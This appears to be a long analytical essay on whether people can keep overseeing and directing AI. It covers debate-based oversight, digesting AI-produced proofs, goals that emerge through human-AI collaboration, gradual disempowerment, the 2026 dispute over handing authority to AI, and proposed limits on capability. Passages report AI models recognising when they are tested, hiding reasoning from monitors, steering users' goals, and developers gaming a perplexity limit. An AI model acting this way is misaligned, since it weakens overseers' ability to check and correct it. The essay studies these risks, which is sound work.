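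Another way to check such results is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person. If one says that a program is safe, the other might object to line 40, and the first then has to defend that line. The dispute narrows until the person can settle a small point without understanding the rest. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

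Debate between AI models works well when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested people on stories they had not read. They answered 88% of questions correctly after watching a debate between models that had read the stories, compared with 60% without help. But a researcher judging a superhuman AI may have all the information and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate gave mixed results when weaker AI judges saw the same material as the debaters.

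In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability widens. They had models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to oversee the other, and measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden backdoors in code. These estimates already allow for a chain of AI overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger one. Success fell further when the system at the top was even stronger.

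A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that its opponent cannot find the flawed one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof assumes that small errors in the parts do not change the conclusion much, which may not hold for a long chain of reasoning.

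The 2026 studies are not very encouraging either. Shi and colleagues' experiment showed that reading an AI's arguments can make people worse at noticing its mistakes, so arguments seem to help a weaker judge mainly when they end in something the judge can check. Li and colleagues found that AI monitors also miss a good deal. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so critics may have less to examine in future.

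### Digestion

Terence Tao calls absorbing a proof, simplifying it and connecting it to the rest of mathematics "digestion" (Nautilus, 2026). The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that this is what mathematicians are really after. He observed that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they don't want a list of answers and that "what they want is understanding".

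As a young man, Thurston got far ahead of other mathematicians in the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved theorems so quickly that they began advising students to stay away from the field. He thought many good questions remained, but outsiders found his papers hard to get into. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many others joined him.

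A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that all of the hundreds of results mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold. But almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and Maynard said that what mathematicians really wanted was to know why it was true. They can't yet learn that from Alpöge's code, which he has called "full of garbage". He expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

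Some mathematicians therefore think he released it too early. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari defended the release, arguing that other people could now start work on explaining the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a draft guide to the proof's methods within two days, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

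Many mathematicians will gladly work on the Riemann hypothesis, but most AI results will attract far fewer readers. If each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October took three specialists four weeks apiece to digest, the total would be 8,664 weeks of work, or about 188 person-years at 46 working weeks a year. Even if the Lean code that came with 45% of the manuscripts halved the time needed to digest those, the total would still be about 146 person-years.

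The reading times are made up, and the real backlog could be much smaller. The manuscripts cover only 372 problems, so specialists could share some of the work, and many of the results may not deserve so much attention. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, points out that an AI could prove that the square of any multiple of 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of any multiple of 3 is divisible by 9, and continue forever without a new idea. Digesting only the best tenth of the manuscripts would take about 19 person-years, but somebody would first have to pick out that tenth. If a release of this size came every month, digesting all of it would occupy about 2,260 specialists full time.

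### Can AI do the explaining?

AI can explain its own results, and it is already doing so. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page account of the Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they studied it. According to Woit, once they released the Lean code, other groups had AI agents write their own explanations and began publishing them within hours.

AI explanations should shrink the backlog. If good ones cut the reading time from four weeks to one, the 722 manuscripts would take 47 person-years instead of 188. Nautilus describes AI's mathematical writing as quite primitive, but developers can probably fix that. Two limits are harder to overcome. A person still has to read the explanation, so people will fall behind again if AI produces results faster than it makes them easier to read. Some true statements may also have no short explanation, and better writing would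 help only so much with those.

Readers may also mistake a pleasant explanation for understanding. A mathematician quoted by Fortune (2026) suggests the stricter test of whether you could regenerate the result yourself from the idea. Someone who understands why x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x at or above −1 can work out without help that the claim fails below −1, because x + 1 becomes negative there while the other factor, (x − 1)², stays positive. For a research result, a reader could show understanding by explaining which step breaks when an assumption is dropped, finding a planted error, or adapting the method to a related problem. A reader who can do these things only with the AI's help has a useful tool but does not yet understand the proof.

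### How institutions have responded

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their papers. Its programme committee was worried about papers whose authors could not answer basic questions about them. Under the 2027 rules in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors may use AI, but they must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them explains the work. AI may help with the slides. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a human author must appear and give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

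The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, so the videos are a quick test compared with reading the papers. But an author can fairly easily pass without much understanding by rehearsing a script that an AI wrote. Yates recommends seminars and discussions, where people have to defend an argument and connect it to other ideas. These are much harder to fake but take everyone more time.

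The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried to limit submissions. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes (Maruccia, 2026). Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and on 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. A cap on each person does little to reduce the total if more people submit, and submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

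Other proposals would change what mathematicians get credit for. Nautilus reports that many mathematicians want PhD students to digest results and explain them to others, as well as solve problems. Yates wants journals to require authors to say what is new, why it matters and what part AI played. The Clay Mathematics Institute already rewards understanding to some extent, because it awards a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute has said that formal verification alone won't earn Alpöge's proof the $1 million and that mathematicians must also understand it.

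Ted Chiang imagined where this might lead in "Catching crumbs from the table", a short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with greatly enhanced minds, make all the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary humans cannot take in. Some human scientists have given up. The rest interpret metahuman research, partly by taking apart metahuman devices to learn how they work. The editorial argues that this is worthwhile science, and that human researchers may find uses that the metahumans missed because they no longer notice what ordinary people need.

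## Can humans keep setting the goals?

The human scientists in Chiang's story can no longer do the best research, but they still know what ordinary people need. In real projects too, people might leave the work to AI and go on deciding what it is for. Fourati and colleagues argue that some work will always require this, however capable AI becomes. They give three grounds for involving people:

| Ground | Example | Does it last as AI improves? |
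|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | A person tastes the recipes an AI devises | Only while people have useful abilities that AI lacks |
| Normative or developmental value | A scientist does part of an analysis to develop judgement | Yes, while people value taking part |
| Target emergence | A designer finds out what to aim for by comparing drafts | Yes |

Target emergence is supposed to last even if AI is better at everything and nobody values participation for its own sake.

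### How a target emerges

Fourati and colleagues define a target as a "criterion-bearing evaluative structure" that at least partly determines what counts as success, relevance, improvement or failure at a given time. A target is the standard by which people judge the work, and it can include a budget, a taste, the needs of an audience or the norms of a discipline.

Changing the target is different from changing the product or the method. Suppose someone asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes the product, and asking for several rough sketches first changes the method. If they look at the pictures and realise that they want a quiet neighbourhood café instead, they have changed the target.

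Fourati and colleagues mention a case in which people start out caring equally about quality and cost, then find that cost hardly varies. Suppose, for example, that an engineering team asks an AI for a soil sensor that is cheap and durable, and gives the two aims equal weight. The AI offers three designs. The team scores the worst design on each aim 0 and the best 1.

| Design | Cost | Lifetime | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on lifetime |
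|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | 3 years | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | $21 | 6 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | $22 | 9 years | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the designs tie. The team then notices that the cheapest and most expensive designs are only $2 apart, so it puts 80% of the weight on lifetime and prefers C. It couldn't have known that this weighting was sensible before seeing the designs. If prices had ranged from $20 to $200, equal weights might have been reasonable.

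The team's wishes may not have changed. Perhaps the team would always have paid up to $5 for each extra year of use. In that case it has only learned some prices, and an AI that knew about the $5 could have chosen C without asking.

But suppose the team looks at C more closely and sees that the sealed case that makes it last nine years also stops farmers from replacing a broken part. The team decides it wants a sensor farmers can repair, even if it needs a new battery every three years. The team now judges designs by a standard nobody had in mind at the start.

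In Fourati and colleagues' terms, interaction would have *revealed* the target if the team had always been willing to pay $5 a year but had never said so. It would have *refined* the target if "durable" had come to mean "survives nine winters in wet clay". When the team replaces long life with ease of repair, interaction *constitutes* a new target. Only refinement and constitution give people a lasting role, because AI could get better at guessing existing wishes without people having to reveal them.

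Many tasks have no emergent target. People already know what they want from a unit conversion, and once the sensor team has settled on a standard, it can leave the detailed design to AI.

### Preferences that form during the choice

A good deal of research supports the idea that people build some preferences while choosing. Fourati and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who held that people's preferences depend partly on how they are asked about them. They also cite work on the compromise effect, in which adding an option makes a middle one more attractive. If the AI added a $40 sensor that lasts ten years, the team might feel more comfortable paying $22. The paper also draws on Herbert Simon's theory that people look for something good enough and adjust that standard as they learn what is available. A team that would have accepted five years may insist on eight after seeing design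 C.

These findings suggest that people don't always begin with a complete set of wishes. They don't show how often engineers or scientists change their standards, or by how much. The compromise effect shows that some changes are arbitrary, since adding the $40 sensor gives the team no new reason to like the $22 one.

A direct test would be to give people the same brief, show them different sequences of AI drafts, and check whether they end up judging by different standards. Fourati and colleagues suggest running this test with experts designing a chart, but they have not done so. They also point out that ordinary changes of mind could produce similar results.

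### Could an AI predict where the person would end up?

Fourati and colleagues argue that small uncertainties compound, so even an AI that knew people well would struggle to predict what they would want after looking at a hundred drafts and produce that at once. In their simplest model, a target has two possible values and a 5% chance of switching between them in each round. The chance of correctly predicting the target in all 100 rounds is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

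Predicting only the end of the process is no easier in this model, because the target keeps switching back and forth. After 100 rounds, the AI's prediction could be no better than a coin toss. Suppose instead that the team has a 5% chance in each round of noticing the repair problem, and that once it does, it never returns to its old standard. The AI would have at most a 5% chance of naming the round in which the team changed its mind, but it could be 99.4% sure that the change would happen by round 100. So the AI can predict what people will end up wanting only if their wishes settle. Fourati and colleagues claim only that some paths are unpredictable, and nobody has measured how common those are.

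Fourati and colleagues' better reply is that a correct prediction may not be enough. Suppose the AI foresees that a person who asks for a modern coffee shop will end up wanting a quiet café, and draws the café immediately. The person may reject it because they have not made the comparisons that would have led them to want it. If the AI adds an explanation that persuades the person, Fourati and colleagues would say that the explanation has compressed the exchange into one message, and that the person has still taken part in forming the target.

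This keeps a person involved, but perhaps only long enough to read a message and agree. It also applies only to what Fourati and colleagues call human-driven targets, which depend on a person's continuing judgement. Nothing in the theory rules out a company letting an AI decide what makes a good sensor. The theory gives a good reason why people can't hand over forming their own wishes, but it doesn't follow that anyone will ask what those wishes are.

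### Are reactions enough?

Fourati and colleagues think people can work out what they want just by answering yes or no to a series of proposals, because a proposal may alert them to a trade-off they had missed. Yes-or-no answers can also do a lot to direct a project, since ten can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities and 20 between about a million.

The person still chooses only among the options the AI offers. A client who turns down four designs for a house greatly affects the result, but nobody would call the client its architect. The theory supports a claim to participation, and Fourati and colleagues treat authorship separately, as one of the normative reasons for involving people. Someone who says that farmers must be able to replace the battery contributes more than someone who only rejects design C, because the AI can apply that standard to every later design.

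### Who chooses the drafts?

If people work out what they want by looking at drafts, whoever chooses the drafts partly controls what they come to want. If every design the AI offers has a sealed case described as "maintenance-free", the team might come to value this and never think about repairs, which would benefit a company that sells replacements. Fourati and colleagues use the term *target collapse* for people narrowing their aims too early around a few options, and they warn that users may later adopt the AI's priorities as their own. Ju and Aral found that advertisements made with AI resembled one another more, which would be consistent with target collapse, but they compared only the advertisements and not what people had wanted.

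Fourati and colleagues accept that an AI can't avoid influencing a target that emerges through interaction. They object to manipulation, by which they mean influence that undermines a person's ability to notice it, question it or change course. They recommend systems that show how a target has changed, keep alternatives available and let users return to earlier versions.

Those features would help, but this objection remains the most serious of the three. If the team had no settled wish at the start, nobody can show that the AI led it away from one. People have to judge the process instead, and they would struggle to notice subtle steering by a system much more capable than they are. The experiment with different sequences of drafts could also help here. If people's final standards depended heavily on which drafts they saw first, that would support the theory of target emergence, but it would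 also mean whoever arranges the drafts largely sets the goal.

### The last word and real influence

A person has the last word on a project if nothing goes ahead without their approval. They have influence if wanting something else would have changed the outcome. In Britain, a bill becomes law only with the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, so the laws would be much the same whoever was monarch. Farmers who might buy the sensor are in the opposite position. They never approve a design, but they influence it as long as the company wants to sell to them.

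Someone who approves a long run of proposals may still have influence, because others may avoid proposing what they expect that person to reject. Approval becomes a formality when the person can no longer tell which proposals they would want to reject, and this can happen just because proposals arrive too fast.

Suppose a research director needs 30 minutes to assess a proposal properly, and so can assess 16 in an eight-hour day. If AI agents send 160 proposals a day, the director can spend three minutes on each or assess a tenth of them properly. Suppose also that one proposal in 20 would take the research in a direction the director doesn't want, which makes 160 unwanted proposals over 20 working days. By assessing 16 randomly chosen proposals a day, the director would catch about 16 of the unwanted ones and let about 144 through. The director could still use the sample to estimate the share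 of unwanted proposals to within two or three percentage points.

The director could ask another AI to pick out the proposals that need attention, but that AI would then control what the director considers. The director could instead approve budgets, limits and general aims, and leave individual proposals to the agents. Heads of large organisations already work like this. They keep real influence if they find out when somebody exceeds the limits and can still undo what was done.

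Skimming is also a problem when people form their goals by looking at drafts, because those who barely look don't find out what they want. A team that approved design C in three minutes might notice the sealed case only after a factory had made 10,000 sensors.

### Who answers for a decision nobody could assess?

Fourati and colleagues count accountability among the normative reasons for keeping people involved, because someone who must answer for a result may need to inspect and contest it first. But an organisation can also keep someone in place to be answerable without giving them the time or knowledge to assess the results.

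Anyone who signs off on work is answerable for it, which means they should be able to say what they checked and why they relied on the rest. Whether they are also to blame for a mistake depends on what they could have done about it. A physician who had half an hour and the right training, but approved an AI's recommendation unread, is clearly at fault. If the hospital allows three minutes for each recommendation, more of the fault lies with the managers who set that pace. If the developer exaggerated how reliable the system was, the developer bears some of the fault too. The physician should still refuse to sign if three minutes are plainly too few, although that is a lot to ask of someone whose colleagues all sign.

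A signature would be more informative if it recorded what the signer had assessed. Liu did this for the proof about random rotations, so readers could decide how far to trust the parts that no human had finished checking. A patient can't easily make that judgment, so in medicine the hospital that chose the system should answer for whatever the physician had no real chance to check.

### Losing direction without a takeover

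An organisation can slow down to give people time to judge what they approve, but its competitors may not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in this way, without any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why these systems serve people. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work. Firms need employees, who then spend their wages, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. The researchers think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, though we hardly notice it because it has never been absent. States that live off oil revenue suggest what happens without it, since they can more easily ignore their citizens when they need less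 tax from them.

The process they describe has several steps:

1. AI comes to make better and faster decisions than people about things like investment and suppliers.
2. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that give AI more authority.
3. People and firms expect further automation and invest less in human skills, so fewer people can judge what AI does.
4. The firms that profit use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.
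5. People keep their formal authority, but AI drafts the laws, advises politicians on them and carries them out. Anyone who wants to review its decisions needs more AI to do so.

This can happen without any AI disobeying anyone, and people may be getting richer as it does. Kulveit and colleagues do not analyse research, but they say similar arguments could apply to it. Scientists who dislike a project can now argue against it, refuse to work on it or resign. A laboratory can ignore them more easily if AI agents do its work.

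Some evidence already exists for the early steps, such as Anthropic's report that human code review has become a bottleneck. The later steps are much more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether human influence is declining by tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts treat society as passively driven by technology. He notes that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. In practice, people who expect to lose power tend to organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one system spreads to the others. But Jedlička is right that this leaves little room for resistance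 to succeed. He expects instead that major social conflict could break out before the most advanced AI arrives.

A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, estimates that this danger is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend). The post also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so well-aligned AI might make better decisions and even give people more effective control over what happens to them. Society could also deal with problems as they arise.

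That last point depends on timing. Workers can strike over a problem only while their employers still need them, and voters can respond only while they understand enough to see what has gone wrong. Some early losses of influence are easy to reverse, but the case for waiting weakens as people come to depend on AI to tell them how things are going.

Matthew Barnett goes further in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He asks whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view, and compares it to the aristocracy's loss of influence through the industrial revolution, which most people do not now regret. But the aristocracy lost its influence to other people. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much the interests of AI systems count, and on whether people would still live well, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

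### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry agree because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged his listeners to reject the idea, and OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his personal view.

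A week after the essay appeared, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once that was safe. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. If AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than anyone else, refusing to give it control looks irrational and perhaps unethical.

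Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people, and described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. The article included his view that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if their involvement makes those decisions worse. It also included Anthropic's response that he has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

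Rival executives had already opposed a handover to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes much of the post. In it, he accused Axios of confusing AI that runs the world with AI that completes a task, such as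 driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction fits his remark about life-critical cases, because he could support self-driving cars and still oppose government by AI. It fits the economy he suggested in 2024 less well, since distributing a society's resources is a large part of governing it, though he offered that economy only as one possibility. His denial also doesn't settle what some of his employees believe, and Axios relied on unnamed sources for that. Everyone quoted from the companies has a commercial interest in seeming to be on the public's side. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, had expressed the kind of resistance Jedlička expects when he said that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity,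 "not to robots, not to agents".

It is also hard to separate tasks from decisions about society. An AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish has to decide how severe the side effects may be in exchange for a longer life. If doctors and patients work out which trade-off they want only by comparing possible drugs, leaving the whole task to AI also lets it set part of the goal. Many such tasks could add up to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if no government gave up its formal powers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar. He expects that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science.

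Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI leaders know people don't want a handover but have no stable plan for avoiding one if they build superintelligence. Amodei would not yet let Claude build successive frontier models fully autonomously because he does not expect that to be safe, and he wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he did not say where those limits should be.

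## Can the gap be kept small, by slowing AI or by raising human ability?

By early December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published ideas for limiting how far or how fast AI advances. Such limits could keep the gap between AI and people from growing. The alternative is to raise human ability, by teaching people what AI has discovered or by changing their brains and bodies.

### Limits relative to people

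On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

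The most developed detail is the yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

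log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Take a text of just two tokens:

- A model that gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a log-perplexity of (ln 2 + ln 8)/2, or 1.39, and a perplexity of 4.
- A model that gave them 1/2 and 1/2 has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2.

The first model was as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens, and the second as someone guessing between two.

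GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose only from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% at that point. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

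### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also described three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit.

Perplexity is a measure of pretraining, so it misses what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published figures with Anthropic's version of a general capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers:

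| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concluded that loss, his name for log-perplexity, "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Similarly, thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful.

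The measure is also easy to game. A developer could stay within the limit by changing its training so that the model predicts the test text slightly worse without becoming any less capable.

Kaplan also worries that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic's larger models also do better on its automated misalignment tests, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. These scores are weaker evidence, because models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

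Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning and that different developers' figures are hard to compare. He had also asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. His figures are a strong argument against relying on perplexity alone, since a developer could comply with a perplexity limit and still produce a much more capable model.

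### Limiting the rate

Two other proposals, neither of them law, would restrict how quickly AI improves. A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports that California's governor has recommended letting the state cap the computing power a company gives to AI doing AI research.

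Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. If each model now takes 120 days to produce the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days, making progress a little over half as fast. If AI later cut the 120 days to ten, the same wait would make the cycle 100 days instead of ten. However good AI became at research, a 90-day wait would allow only about four new generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, although each generation could still be a large step.

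Releasing new models more slowly would narrow the pace gap somewhat by giving people more time to learn each model's weaknesses before the next one arrived, but it would not change how fast a finished model works. OpenAI's agents would have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same 88 hours whether the next model came in a month or a year.

### What would a limit have to measure to protect joint work?

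Altman and Brockman state their principle relative to people, but perplexity involves no comparison with people. A bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar does, and would permanently ban AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But it is unclear which people and tasks would count. Current models are already better than most mathematicians at finding proofs, while the agents that wrote two AI papers in August failed to match the human authors.

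OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. That makes sense for safety, but it would not necessarily protect co-creation. A company might meet such criteria with AI monitors that reliably catch bad behaviour, even if no person could follow the research or improve it.

To set a limit that protects joint work, a regulator would have to test teams of people and AI. For example, it could take 100 recent AI results in a field, plant serious errors in ten, and give specialists their usual time to review them. It could also compare projects directed by specialists with projects the AI ran alone, as Li and colleagues did with their benchmark of hard-to-notice bugs. If the specialists found few of the errors and their direction made no difference, the gap in that field would already be too wide for joint work. These tests would be slower and more expensive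 than calculating perplexity, and the results would differ between fields. The time allowed matters as much as the model's ability, since specialists who can check a result in a week may find nothing in an hour.

A capability limit by itself would stop the capability gap from growing but would not close the pace gap. Even if developers froze AI at its present level, a laboratory could run ten times as many agents next year, and each researcher would have ten times as much to read. The laboratory could close the pace gap by limiting agents' output to what its staff can review, but it would then face the competitive pressure described earlier.

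### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If people could learn what AI has discovered, the gap could shrink without anyone slowing AI down. The clearest test so far is in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself, so some of its knowledge might be new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract that knowledge and teach it to four of the world's top grandmasters.

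The researchers first looked inside the network for patterns of activity that separated AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from worse alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it was rare in human games and a weaker network could learn it from examples. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern. The grandmasters solved one set of positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, and then solved a new third set. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the third set than on the first. The improvement ranged from a few percentage points to about 42.

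The study had only four players, who each solved a few dozen puzzles, and no control group to show how much of the gain came from practice. The researchers had also discarded ideas that the weaker network could not learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught. Still, these players were already among the best in the world, and they learned something from AlphaZero that human players had apparently missed.

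Go players have improved without any such extraction. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and those moves tended to be better. Choi and colleagues analyzed about 25,000 professional games and found the largest improvement early in the game, where players can prepare at home, and among younger players.

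Teaching can therefore narrow the capability gap. It does less to narrow the pace gap, because AlphaZero needed only hours to go from random moves to superhuman chess. AI can speed up human learning too. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as in an active-learning class, and in less time. But the tutor taught introductory physics, which people already knew how to teach, and a researcher trying to learn a new AI result has no such course to follow.

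### A better pupil is not always a better partner

Learning from an AI may not give a person anything more to add to its work. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the person got 800 right and the stronger AI got 990, including 196 that the person missed. If the AI teaches the person half of those 196 answers, the person gets 898 right, and the capability gap shrinks by roughly half. But the person can still improve on the AI's answers to only six questions.

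The lessons do make the person less harmful. If they override 5% of the answers that only the AI gets right, they spoil about five answers instead of ten. They still correct four of the AI's errors, so the team gets about one fewer answer right than the AI alone, instead of six fewer. Even someone who learned the lessons perfectly could add no more than six correct answers, unless the lessons also helped them see things the AI had missed.

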